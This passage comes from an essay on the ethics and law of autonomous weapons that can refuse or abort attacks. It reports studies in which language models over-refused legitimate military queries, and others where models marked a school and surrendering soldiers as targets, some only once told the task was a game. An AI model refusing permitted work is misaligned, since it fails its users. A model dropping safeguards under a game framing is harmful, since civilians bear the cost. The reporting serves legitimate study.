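If *K* is 20 times *S*, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95. Anyone who sets a threshold *t* also sets the ratio *K*/*S* at *t*/(1 − *t*). At a threshold of 0.5, the two errors count as equally bad. At 0.9, a wrongful attack counts as nine times as bad as the other error, and at 0.99, 99 times as bad.

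Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, arrive at much the same rule from the law. They propose that an attacker may strike an uncertain target when the value of the effect he wants, times the chance of achieving it, exceeds the badness of the unintended harm, times the chance of causing it. To get the effect, he must have identified the target correctly (*p*), the strike must destroy it (*d*), and its destruction must contribute to the wider aim (*n*). The unintended harm occurs if the identification is wrong (1 − *p*) and the strike destroys whatever is there (*d* again). With *V* for the value of the effect, this gives

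*pdnV* > (1 − *p*)*dK*.

If the strike is equally likely to destroy either kind of target, *d* cancels and the threshold is the one above with *S* equal to *nV*. If the enemy can replace a commander by the next morning, *n* is small, so the attacker loses little by sparing him by mistake and should be more certain before striking.

Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formulas mechanically, because nobody can calculate the value of an attack precisely. A human commander can follow that advice, but a software threshold has to be a number.

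The law doesn't specify how certain an attacker must be that a target is legitimate. Under Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, but the drafters never settled how much doubt that takes. Schmitt and Schauss list several national standards. American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. In 2013, the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. The British manual presumes that a person is a civilian only if there is "substantial doubt", and adds that this doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops. An engineer could reasonably translate "near certainty" as a probability of 0.9 or 0.99. The first implies that a wrongful attack is 9 times as bad as a missed target, and the second implies that it is 99 times as bad.

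In practice, a government may choose the wording of the rule, a commander may tighten it for a mission, and an engineer may end up choosing the number the software uses. It is a moral choice whoever makes it. Trials can measure how often the software mistakes a farmer for a fighter, but they can't settle how many missed rocket crews are as bad as one dead farmer. McMahan quotes an editorial in which a defense analyst objected to General McChrystal's restrictions on air strikes in Afghanistan, saying that "the pendulum has swung too far" toward sparing civilians. The analyst and the general could have agreed on every casualty figure and still disagreed about whether the restrictions went too far.

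The rule also has the ugly implication that a weapon may attack someone who is 95% likely to be a civilian. This happens if the target seems important enough to make *S* 20 times *K*, which lowers the threshold to about 0.05. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, rejects any approach that only balances harms for this reason. He argues that a soldier must never intentionally kill someone without a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant, however much is at stake. Beyond that minimum, the certainty required still depends on how harmful each error would be, with extra weight for the difference between killing and letting die. Schmitt and Schauss describe his example of three armed men. A soldier must be reasonably convinced that the men are insurgents if they pose no immediate threat, but needs only a reasonable belief if they seem about to attack a much larger number of people.

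*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) accepts a floor but sets it at the preponderance of the evidence, or more likely than not. It rejects Haque's extra weight above the floor as double-counting, and adds that the weight would be small anyway because soldiers have special duties to protect each other.

In *Duty and Doubt*, Seth Lazar keeps the balancing but changes its inputs. He thinks killing an innocent person is objectively worse if, when the soldier acted, the victim was more likely to be innocent, because taking a bigger risk shows greater disrespect. On this view *K* rises as *p* falls, which makes the rule stricter in the cases that trouble Haque. In *In dubious battle*, Lazar (2018) also argues that a fixed standard for killing, like the criminal court's "beyond a reasonable doubt", faces insurmountable obstacles.

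One of Lazar's objections to special thresholds matters a good deal for software. Suppose a program may ignore any possibility with a probability below 1%. If its designers divided "surrendering" into a dozen gestures, each with a probability of 0.9%, the program would ignore a nearly 11% chance that the man is surrendering. A block should therefore add up all the ways someone might be protected before it compares the total with anything.

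That objection is weaker against Haque's floor, because the law already defines the categories of combatant and civilian. A floor is also useful in practice, because without one a commander who dislikes the block can effectively disable it by declaring every target vital.

### A thousand attacks

Lazar points out that moral philosophy still lacks a theory of how to choose well over a series of decisions when the series carries a different risk from each decision alone. A drone attack at *p* = 0.95 carries a 5% risk of hitting something protected, which may seem tolerable, but a thousand such attacks will hit about 50 protected people or objects.

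In a hypothetical case, commanders order 1,000 attacks, of which 50 are wrongful. A block stops 80% of the wrongful attacks and mistakenly stops 10% of the lawful ones.

| | Wrongful attacks | Lawful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders order | 50 | 950 |
| The block stops | 40 | 95 |
| The weapons carry out | 10 | 855 |

The block prevents 40 wrongful attacks but also stops 95 lawful ones. It is worth having if 40*K* is greater than 95*S*, which means *K* must be more than about 2.4 times *S*. Someone who thinks a wrongful attack is 20 times as bad as a missed target should strongly favor it. The threshold gives the same result. Of the 135 attacks the block stops, 95 are lawful, so *p* is about 0.70 when it raises an alarm. Stopping is right if *K*/(*K* + *S*) is higher than *p*, which again requires *K* to be more than about 2.4 times *S*.

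This also means seven in ten alarms are false. A commander who sees mostly false alarms may want to remove the block even when it does more good than harm.

Whether the block is justified depends heavily on how careful the force already is. If only 10 of the 1,000 attacks are wrongful, the same block prevents 8 of them and stops 99 lawful ones, so a wrongful attack must be more than 12 times as bad as a missed target to justify it. If 200 are wrongful, the block prevents 160 and stops 80 lawful ones, so a wrongful attack need only be more than half as bad as a missed target.

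Official figures may be a poor guide to which case applies. Just Security cites an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal of more than 100 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. They found that one strike in five killed civilians, over 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some of the dead were near a lawful target, so this isn't a rate of wrongful attacks. But many appear to have died because outdated or flawed intelligence led the coalition to mistake civilians for fighters. A block triggered only by emblems and raised hands would have missed most such civilians.

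The example so far assumes that commanders behave as they did before. Suppose instead that they come to rely on the block, check their targets less carefully and order five times as many wrongful attacks, along with the same 950 lawful ones. The block stops 200 of the 250 wrongful attacks, so 50 get through, as many as with no block, and the force also loses 95 lawful attacks. Counting that loss, if *K* is 20 times *S*, the block has no net benefit once wrongful orders reach about four and a half times their old level.

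Galliott and Scholz worry that operators who depend on a more ambitious ethical machine could lose their own skill at moral decisions. They don't raise this worry about their own simpler block, but a commander could come to depend on that too. Experiments would be needed to show whether people would rely on it nearly as much. Their design logs each abort for later review, which is a useful precaution. A force could use the log to judge commanders by the attacks they ordered, including those the block stopped, so that carelessness still has consequences.

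### When reconsidering is a mistake

MacIntosh argues that when an attack is justified, reconsidering it is sometimes wrong. By his account, the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell wants a human to make the decision just before a killing because it is the last chance to reconsider. He compares this to the final phone call to a governor before an execution.

MacIntosh imagines a commander with good aims who has taken the laws of war into account and launched the attack with the best expected moral result. Sometimes she has reason to trust her earlier judgment over her later one. She may have been thinking most clearly at launch, before the confusion of battle, or the attack's horror may be immediate while its benefit is remote. His example is the atomic bombing of Japan. A commander who accepted the traditional reasoning, that the bombing would save more lives than it took, should not radio the planes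 to turn back just because the prospect is horrible. MacIntosh takes no position on whether the traditional account is true.

In other cases, the power to recall a weapon changes what people do. A threat may deter an enemy only if he believes the attacker won't have second thoughts. A radio link for recalling a weapon gives hackers a way in. MacIntosh also imagines a firing squad of drone operators, each of whom can watch his own drone and call it back. As each discovers that his is the one likely to kill, he recalls it, and either nobody carries out the killing or the last to notice bears the guilt alone.

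MacIntosh concedes that new facts can oblige a commander to abort. She should reconsider if she discovers that many more people will die than she predicted, but not if she merely feels the compassion she knew she would feel, because she took that into account at the start. Similarly, he thinks the mistake with landmines is laying them with no plan to deactivate them when the war ends, not that they explode without a human decision.

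MacIntosh discusses a reply suggested by Martha Nussbaum's work. Someone who plans a killing and then can't face it may have learned that any death is worse than he had thought. MacIntosh accepts that this happens, and says that in such cases the weapon should be recallable or able to learn and abort by itself. But he thinks many commanders already know how terrible killing is, and that they can study film and interview witnesses after an attack. That would help with later decisions, but it wouldn't save the person this attack killed.

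His argument is a stronger objection to a human with a recall button than to a block. The driver's raised hands are a new fact, and having software react to them isn't squeamishness. A block on board the drone also doesn't need a radio link, which someone could hack. MacIntosh even thinks that where reconsideration is appropriate, it may be better for a robot to do it, because getting the decision right matters more than who makes it.

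His point about false alarms is stronger. The invented block is eight times as likely to raise an alarm at a wrongful attack as at a lawful one. If *K* is 20 times *S* and planners were 95% sure of the target before launch, an alarm lowers *p* to 0.70 and the weapon should stop. If they were 99.9% sure, the same alarm lowers *p* only to about 0.992, and the weapon should continue. A commander with excellent intelligence can therefore be right to ignore a mediocre detector. But planners with flawed intelligence may feel just as sure, and a block that anyone can override by entering 99.9% won't protect people from their mistakes.

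A block is hardest to reconcile with deterrence. Many philosophers doubt that it is rational to carry out a threat after it has failed to deter. MacIntosh answers that someone who adopts a strategy can come to care about carrying it out for its own sake. He also thinks it may be right to threaten what it would be wrong to do, as many people believe about nuclear retaliation. A weapon that always turned away from protected people would make such a threat empty. That could be a reason to leave the block off nuclear missiles, but an army gains no comparable deterrent from a drone that kills truck drivers who have surrendered.

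## Human agency and responsibility when a weapon refuses an order

People on both sides of the autonomous weapons debate tend to assume that a weapon able to refuse an unlawful order is better than one that can't. Amnesty International (2021) complained that robots, unlike trained personnel, cannot tell legal orders from illegal ones, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for abusive force. *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) quotes Amnesty's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, who lists the inability to "refuse an illegal order" among the machines' failings.

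An engineering answer to the complaint is to build weapons that can refuse orders. Scholz and Galliott's block would give a weapon a crude way to do this, though the weapon would not understand what an order is.

### Whether a blocked commander has obeyed the law

Arthur Holland Michel thinks this answer overlooks that many systems already refuse instructions. In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, he defines refusal as a machine rejecting an instruction, or departing from it, to stay in line with a higher goal. A chatbot, for example, will decline to count to a million. He also counts failsafes and self-destruct features as refusals, so people who call for those features have endorsed refusal, perhaps without noticing.

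He argues that the law of war addresses human intentions, and that people comply with it by meaning to do what it requires and then doing it. If a machine stops someone from breaking the law, that person has not chosen to follow it, because the machine has removed the capacity to do so deliberately. Without that capacity, the person is neither complying nor in breach, so built-in refusal replaces compliance with "some third thing". The more explicitly a refusal system serves legal rules, the more of the user's agency it removes. If lawful use of autonomous weapons depends on human agency, a weapon designed to be more law-abiding could be harder to use lawfully.

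Holland Michel accepts that the practical results might be indistinguishable from those of deliberate compliance. He wants people to examine the third thing, and at least name it, before it reaches the battlefield.

Whether he is right depends a good deal on what the commander was trying to do. In the truck case, she ordered an attack on a lawful target and did not want to kill anyone who was surrendering. When the drone breaks off the attack, it carries out her intention to fight lawfully, using a fact she couldn't have known. Sending a drone that could do this was arguably one way she complied with the law.

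Suppose instead that she orders the drone to destroy a hospital because she wants the patients dead, and it refuses. She has used her agency to attempt a war crime, so the refusal neither takes away her agency nor means that she complied with the law. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes an attempt punishable when someone takes a substantial step toward a crime and fails for reasons independent of their intentions.

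The argument is strongest for a commander who never thinks about the law. She approves every strike her staff propose and trusts the drone to reject the unlawful ones. She doesn't intend to break the law or to follow it, yet her record might show no unlawful strikes. Even so, the treaty rule on precautions applies to the people who plan or decide on an attack, so she may have breached it by not verifying her targets, whatever the drone did afterward.

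A commander who would never bomb a hospital may have the same block on her drone, where it never triggers. Holland Michel's wording suggests that she too has lost the capacity to choose compliance, because the block would have stopped her from doing anything else. A 1969 thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt counts against this. In it, a man does something for his own reasons, unaware that someone would have forced him to do it if he had wavered. Frankfurt argued that the man is still responsible, because the other person played no part in what he did. Since the commander's block never triggers, it plays no part in her decision either.

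A rifle's safety catch also stops a person from firing, and nobody thinks it threatens the laws of war. Holland Michel could answer that the soldier sets the catch herself, and that it works the same way whoever is in front of the rifle. A car that brakes automatically is a closer comparison, because it reacts to the pedestrian. A driver who was looking at his phone deserves no credit when the car stops, but stopping is still what he would have wanted, since he didn't want to hit anyone. He may look at his phone more often because he relies on the brakes. That is a good reason to worry about carelessness, but it doesn't show that the car has taken away his agency.

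The argument has more trouble with the comparison to a human subordinate. A pilot who refuses to bomb a hospital frustrates her commander's intention as completely as software would. If that destroyed the commander's agency, a soldier's duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders would undermine compliance with the law, which can't be right. But Holland Michel could reply, with good reason, that a human being has still chosen to follow the law when the pilot refuses, whereas nobody on the scene has when the drone refuses. The people who installed the block did choose, but they chose months earlier and about attacks in general.

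A soldier who refuses an order takes a risk. Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, records a 1954 government statement that a soldier may refuse a manifestly unlawful order but does so "at his peril". If a court later decides that the order was lawful, his belief that it wasn't is no defense. The prospect of a court-martial discourages soldiers from refusing lightly. It can't deter a drone, so the drone's makers have to test it for unjustified refusals before anyone relies on it.

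### Whether the law requires weapons that can refuse

Grimal and Pollard argue in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* that commanders will sometimes have to use machines that can refuse. The duty to take feasible precautions also covers the choice of weapon, and most of the military manuals they compare treat "feasible" as what is practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. A commander may therefore breach the duty if she has a missile that can check for a hospital next to its target but picks a weapon that will harm more civilians. Grimal and Pollard conclude that a machine able to make such checks "must also be capable of saying 'no,'" as when a ballistic missile finds a hospital beside its target and withdraws or destroys itself.

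They allow for scarcity. A commander with only a few such missiles may save them for attacks where they would do more good.

The first half of this argument is persuasive, but the second half needs another premise. The duty belongs to the people who plan the attack, and it can oblige them to use a machine that checks without giving the machine a duty. A machine that finds a hospital could report it and leave the commander to cancel the attack. It needs the power to refuse only if she can't act on the report in time. That is the case for a jammed drone in its last two seconds, but not for a planning program at headquarters the day before the attack.

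Grimal and Pollard also want machines to look for human flaws behind an order, such as revenge or self-preservation, and to reject orders that are lawful but show human error. The duty to take precautions gives this little support. An enemy barracks doesn't become a protected building because an officer attacks it out of hatred. A machine that refused his order would be enforcing a standard of character that the law of targeting doesn't contain. Their proposal also assumes that future systems will make decisions well enough to count, at first sight, as "conscious", which the argument about precautions doesn't need to assume.

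Even a machine that refused only unlawful orders would need instructions on whose rules to apply. According to Grimal and Pollard, an American soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, while German practice also requires orders to respect human dignity and to be of "use for service". A drone shared by two allies might have to refuse an order from one and carry out the same order from the other.

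They ask, but don't fully investigate, whether the careless commander fulfils her own duty just by launching a weapon, if it can do everything feasible to check a target by itself. They think this is perhaps unlikely, because war is too unpredictable.

### Why commanders want predictable weapons

The military objection to refusal is that people's lives depend on other parts of a plan working. Suppose a drone has to destroy an anti-aircraft gun shortly before a helicopter arrives to collect wounded soldiers. The drone mistakes one of the gun's crew for a man surrendering and breaks off the attack. If the radio is jammed and nobody knows, the helicopter flies into the gun's range. A commander can reduce the risk by holding the helicopter back until someone confirms that the gun is gone, but then the wounded have to wait even when the drone has destroyed it.

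The Pentagon seems to share some of this concern about its office software as well as its weapons. According to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026), OpenAI says that phrase never made it into the version the two sides signed. Udinmwen (2026), in *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, describes the same request. (Whether a supplier may limit what a military does with its product, which Anthropic and the Pentagon have fought over in court, is a question about authority.)

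The need for reliability doesn't justify obedience to every order. Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) argues that military effectiveness justifies at most a qualified duty to obey, which depends on whether the person giving the order respects the legal limits on war powers. A commander has no legitimate interest in a drone that reliably bombs hospitals, but she can fairly object to one that refuses lawful orders or refuses at random.

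A weapon that refuses orders can also be predictable. If it refuses every strike within 200 meters of a listed hospital, a commander can check the list and plan around it, but she can't plan for refusals that come from a classifier reacting to odd shadows.

Recent tests of language models, none involving a weapon in service, show that refusal rates vary widely. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 realistic queries that a model might consider unsafe. They put these to 31 public models, searched the answers for phrases such as "I can't", and had another model sort the flagged answers into refusals, deflections and cases where the model lacked the information. Outright refusals ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and up to 21.3% of a model's answers were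 deflections. On 1,500 variations of these queries written by language models, refusals ranged from 8.9% to 84.7%.

FitzGerald's group works for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and so has a commercial interest in the problem. The veterans also chose queries that were likely to cause refusals, so the rates don't describe ordinary military use.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) got a very different result with 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The researchers tested 21 models and counted any response that didn't pick one of the three options as a refusal. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. The researchers had screened the questions for violent content, and choosing an answer about proportionality doesn't help anyone carry out an attack.

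Both groups measured refusals of requests they considered legitimate. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment on requests to break humanitarian law. In it, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts, including requests for advice on targeting civilians, and most models refused more than 90% of them.

Models behave differently when they are asked to label an image. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) asked models to mark targets in drone and satellite pictures. Most of the drone scenes were computer-generated. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that the tests covered 14 models from eight developers. The models rarely refused, and those that did usually continued once the testers told them it was a game. In the drone pictures, the models often marked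 surrendering or incapacitated soldiers as targets, so the driver beside the truck could not have relied on the models.

One set of satellite pictures that Vals AI gave the models showed a school next to a military complex in Minab, Iran. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of 32 trials. Three OpenAI models never marked it when the task was presented as real, but did in 28% to 41% of trials when it was presented as a game. Vals AI didn't ask the models to decide on strikes, which they typically refuse to do, and didn't measure their accuracy in a working weapon.

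So the same kind of software refuses nearly everything or hardly anything, depending on how someone asks. A refusal also doesn't necessarily reflect a judgment about the order. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models for help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that had justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In most cases they engaged with what was wrong with the rule but declined to help anyway. A pilot who refuses an order can usually explain how her reasons led her to refuse, and a court can examine whether those reasons were good.

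### Who can override a refusal

How much agency a commander loses, and how much predictability, depends largely on whether she can overrule the machine.

If the commander can override the refusal alone, it is really a warning. Holland Michel's argument has little force in that case, because the commander still decides whether to follow the law. Responsibility is also clearer, because a commander who attacks after the drone has reported a red cross can't claim she didn't know about it. But a warning won't stop a commander who wants to commit a crime, and it may not stop a busy one. In the earlier invented example, 95 of the block's 135 alarms were false. If the commander correctly overrode 80 of those and wrongly overrode 10 of the 40 real ones, the force would lose only 15 lawful attacks and still avoid 30 wrongful ones. If she got tired of false alarms and overrode every alarm, the block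 would prevent none of the 40 wrongful attacks.

Requiring a second person to agree makes it harder for one angry or exhausted officer to override the weapon's refusal. Arkin's governor similarly requires two keys to change its legal constraints. The second person must be independent enough to say no, so a legal adviser outside the commander's chain of command is a better choice than a lieutenant whose career depends on her. Getting that agreement also takes time, and people could die during the delay if the target is about to fire.

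Only a block that nobody can override would stop a whole unit intent on a massacre. Such a block also best fits Holland Michel's description, but its mistakes are the hardest to correct. Grimal and Pollard compare robot refusal to the anti-stall systems that lower an aircraft's nose when a pilot has raised it too far. They concede in a footnote that a malfunctioning system of this kind led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max in 2019. The system relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings, and it kept pushing the nose down against the pilots' efforts. Two crashes killed 346 people. The pilots could in principle have switched the system off, but they first had to work out what was happening.

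For the drone diving at the truck, the distinction partly disappears. Its radio is jammed, so nobody can override its refusal, whatever the manual says. The commander could authorize an override before launch, but then she would be deciding to ignore a surrender before anyone had surrendered. It would be better for advance permission to list the alarms she may disregard, such as one triggered by a marking her lawyers have already found to be fake, and to leave the check for raised hands on.

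### Who answers for the result

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) is the standard source for the claim that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible because a machine's behavior came between the human act and the result. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender, an act for which someone would stand trial if humans had done it.

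Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible for the deaths. The programmers may have warned the military that the system could attack the wrong targets, and the more it learns and chooses for itself, the less they control what it does. The commander's order didn't determine whom the machine attacked. The machine can't suffer, so nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, whose actions no adult fully controls but who isn't fully responsible for them either. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because fighting justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

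One could reply that the commander accepts the risk when she launches the weapon, as she does with artillery that sometimes misses. Sparrow, who anticipated this reply, thinks it treats the machine as an ordinary weapon and becomes less fair to the commander the more autonomous the machine is. But treating today's weapons as ordinary seems right, because they follow rules and classifier scores. If trials show that a drone fails to recognize one surrender in fifty, whoever approves its use has accepted that rate and can be asked to defend it.

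Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, similarly replies that people can use autonomous systems to extend their own will, in a controlled way that keeps them responsible. HCSS's *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025) instead takes up collective moral responsibility, in which designers, officials and commanders can share responsibility for something that none of them brought about alone. This fits how militaries build and use weapons, but if fifty people are each slightly responsible, the victims may find that nobody does anything about the harm.

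A person can be morally responsible for what a weapon does without being convicted for it. Human Rights Watch sees obstacles to holding operators criminally liable for the unpredictable actions of a machine they can't understand, and to suing programmers and developers. The state is still responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation, but victims may reasonably want more than money.

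*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) focuses more on the risk that people will use machines to avoid feeling responsible. It describes AI as a "moral car wash" that lets leaders see violence as technically authorized instead of as their own act. A refusal system could make this worse, because an officer might tell himself that the drone would have stopped the attack if it were wrong. He would be taking the lack of a refusal to mean that the attack was lawful, when the drone had only checked for two raised hands and a red cross.

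Now suppose the weapon holds fire and the fighter it spared kills ten people.

If the fighter really had surrendered, the law protected him at that moment, and breaking off the attack was right. He is responsible for what he did later. There may also be a case against a commander who knew that nobody was nearby to take the fighter prisoner and made no other plan. If the fighter faked the surrender to kill, he committed perfidy, and the blame is again mainly his. If the ten were enemy soldiers whom he killed in an ordinary firefight, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. Soldiers may lawfully kill each other in war, so a death for which nobody is to blame isn't necessarily a responsibility gap.

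The harder case is a false alarm. The fighter was lifting an ammunition box above his head, the software classified this as a surrender, and he went on to shoot ten villagers. He is still a murderer, but the villagers' families will also want to know why the drone turned away. Who else is responsible depends on what people knew beforehand. If the manufacturer hid a high error rate, it should answer for that. If the defense ministry knew the rate and accepted it to avoid killing people who surrender, it should have to justify that decision, and it may be able to. If the commander knew the rate and sent one drone with no backup to protect a village, she is partly responsible for the failure.

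None of these people is likely to face a war crimes trial for the restraint itself, because humanitarian law doesn't require anyone to attack, though they could face an inquiry or a disciplinary hearing. The moral standard is probably lower too, if allowing ten deaths is less bad than causing them. A human soldier who held fire because he reasonably thought he saw a surrender would usually escape blame, even if ten people died. (A soldier who knowingly spares a lawful target out of mercy is a different case.) So if a designer took similar care and the software made a similar mistake, the fact that nobody is guilty doesn't show that the machine created a responsibility gap.

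Assigning responsibility depends largely on records. If the drone can only call off attacks that a human has ordered, investigators can find out who gave the order, when the drone broke off and which image triggered the abort. If the drone also chooses whom to attack, there may be no order to attack this particular fighter and no abort to investigate. The software might have scanned him along with hundreds of other people and moved on. To find out why it spared him, investigators would need a record of everyone it decided not to attack.

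## The freedom to spare a lawful target

Suppose the drone reaches the truck and the driver, an enemy soldier, is asleep in the cab. The law permits killing him, so a weapon could strike in every such case and still comply fully. Soldiers with an equally easy and lawful shot have sometimes chosen not to take it, and some critics of autonomous weapons think war would be worse if nobody could make that choice.

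The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several of these cases under the name "naked soldiers". One of the men really was naked. The poet Robert Graves, sniping in the First World War, saw a German taking a bath, disliked the idea of shooting him and handed the rifle to his sergeant, who did. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, quote another case, from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and clutching his trousers. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but felt that "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'". (He also admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed.)

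The fullest account comes from Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War. He and a corporal crept by night to a spot overlooking the Austrian trenches, and in the morning he watched the men there drinking coffee. He took aim at a young officer, who then lit a cigarette, and Lussu wanted one too. He believed in the war and knew it was his duty to fire, but he thought that picking out one man and killing him would be murder, unlike leading a hundred men against another hundred. He asked if the corporal would shoot instead, and the corporal said no.

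Walzer thinks all these men could rightly have fired. In his view, they held back because they noticed that the enemy was a fellow creature doing something ordinary. A handful of memoirs can establish that this happens, but not how often.

Philosophers call an act supererogatory, or beyond duty, if it is good to do but not wrong to leave undone. Renic, in *Battlefield Mercy*, applies the idea to soldiers who refrain from killing an enemy they are morally and legally entitled to kill. But a merciful soldier may be breaking a duty to his own side. American military law allows the death penalty for a soldier who willfully fails to do his utmost to engage or destroy enemy troops. Some philosophers conclude that an act can't be beyond duty if it breaks one. Renic disagrees, siding with Frances Kamm. In her example, a woman on her way to a lunch appointment comes across a car crash and offers the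 victim one of her kidneys. She breaks her promise to be at lunch, but her offer is still far more than anyone could demand of her.

A lunch matters little compared with a kidney, but a soldier's duty to his comrades matters a great deal. Renic therefore limits praiseworthy mercy to targets who pose no immediate physical threat. Sparing someone who is about to shoot is unjust, and sparing someone who has surrendered is required, so mercy applies to the cases in between. In one of his examples, British helicopter pilots in the 1991 Gulf War circled over Iraqi tanks as a warning so that the crews could escape before the attack. A drone could do much the same for the sleeping driver by making a noisy pass and waiting for him to run.

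### Harm below the legal limit

These stories matter to the debate because the law of war never requires anyone to attack. Shany and Shereshevsky, in *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, describe the law as a ceiling on the harm an army may do. Harm stays below that limit because people hold back, whether out of compassion, to make reconciliation easier after the war, or for no apparent reason. A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target it found would turn the law's permission into an instruction, and harm would rise to the limit. The argument assumes that machines obey the law at least as well as people do, so making the software better at following the law wouldn't answer it.

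An invented example shows how this could happen. Soldiers encounter 1,000 enemy fighters, all lawful targets, and kill 950 of them. They also wrongly kill 30 civilians. In the same situation, machines would kill all 1,000 fighters and wrongly kill five civilians. Replacing the soldiers with machines would therefore cut wrongful killings by five-sixths but raise total deaths from 980 to 1,005. Someone who considers only deaths should prefer the machines if a civilian's death is more than twice as bad as a fighter's, because the machines would kill 25 fewer civilians and 50 more fighters.

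Nobody has to program a weapon to attack every lawful target, though. Arkin's ethical governor withholds fire from a lawful target unless the mission's orders also require the attack. Much restraint also comes from commanders who decide to leave a barracks or a bridge alone, and they could keep doing that with machines. But the restraint of the person at the trigger would disappear. A cheap drone can also keep searching without getting bored, so it might find many lawful targets that soldiers would have missed. To stay as far below what the law allows as before, commanders would have to write into their orders some of the restraint that used to happen without orders.

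Shany and Shereshevsky concede that engineers might one day build weapons that sometimes hold back where the law permits an attack, and that this would weaken their argument. But they see few signs that states plan to build such weapons. They also warn that a machine that imitated human restraint might pick up human fear, hatred and desire for revenge.

### Why the choice might matter in itself

Their other argument doesn't depend on how many people die. Shany and Shereshevsky think that human dignity includes being part author of one's own life, and that this requires a future that isn't already fixed. While a human controls the weapon, he can decide not to fire and the person in his sights can hope that he will. Once a machine takes over, neither the person who sent it nor the person it attacks can reasonably expect anything but the programmed result. Compassion isn't essential to this,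 because a soldier who spares someone on a whim has also made a choice. (The objection that a machine treats its victim as a mere object is a different argument from dignity.)

An army could satisfy one of these arguments and fail the other. If its soldiers were free to spare people but never did, they would keep their choice, but the army would do the most harm the law allows. Machines that spared one lawful target in twenty would keep harm below that limit, but no human would have chosen whom to spare.

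The argument from choice is easier to accept for the attacker than for the target. Lussu clearly had a choice, which he would have lost if a machine had taken his place. The driver is asleep, and if he woke and saw the drone, he couldn't tell whether a person was flying it. His fate also isn't as fixed as Shany and Shereshevsky suggest, since he could run, raise his hands or be saved by the weather. With an autonomous weapon, he loses only the hope that somebody will look at him and decide to spare him, and he loses that only if a person would otherwise have been looking.

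Shany and Shereshevsky also require very little of the human, only the formal ability to say no, even under heavy pressure. Their objection therefore doesn't extend to software that recommends targets for a person to approve. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, describe people using such systems to authorize as many as 80 targets in an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. A person working at that speed can still refuse, but is unlikely to notice a cigarette. If choice matters partly because it lets people spare a life, that person's choice has lost most of its value.

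Alex Leveringhaus had already made a related argument in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018). He objects that an autonomous weapon lacks the ability to do otherwise. A soldier can put his gun down because he pities the man in front of him, but a machine that has selected a target will attack it. Leveringhaus doesn't object that the machine decides who dies, because he sees it as carrying out a decision that its programmers made. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), he adds that his argument rests on the common-sense view that killing is rarely desirable, even when it is permissible. The argument therefore doesn't depend on dignity or on the target having any right to live.

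A drone that breaks off when it detects raised hands can do otherwise only in the sense that its program has two possible outcomes. Leveringhaus means the human capacity to refuse an order, including for reasons nobody wrote down in advance. Even so, his objection is much weaker against a drone that can only hold fire than against one with the full choice. If an operator sent the drone against this truck, he had a chance to spare the sleeping driver, and the abort function can only improve the driver's odds. If the drone has the full choice, it's possible that no human ever considers this driver.

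Both arguments are meant to raise the standard that autonomous weapons must meet, not to support an absolute ban. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that the loss of choice could be worth it if machines reduced death and suffering enough, and Leveringhaus says the same about replacing human agency. But they don't say how many lives machines would have to save, so the arguments are hard to apply to a case like the invented one, where 25 civilians live and 50 more fighters die.

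### What mercy costs other people

Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, argues that a fighter has no right to be spared beyond what the law of war already gives him. Further mercy usually transfers risk to the merciful soldier's own side.

Zając's example is Ulysses Grant, who commanded the Union armies in the American Civil War. When the Confederates evacuated Richmond, Grant saw their troops escaping and didn't have the heart to turn his artillery on them. He also expected to capture them soon. Over the following week, those troops fought his men in some of the most desperate combat of the war, and Grant worried that they would get away and become guerrillas. Unlike a private, he had the authority to take that risk and some idea of how big it was. Zając concludes that when ordinary soldiers in a just war spare lawful targets, they probably do more harm than good on average.

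One of Walzer's cases supports him. At Anzio in the Second World War, the British soldier Raleigh Trevelyan saw a German wandering at sunrise and had him scared off instead of shot. A sergeant complained that the man would report exactly where the British trenches were.

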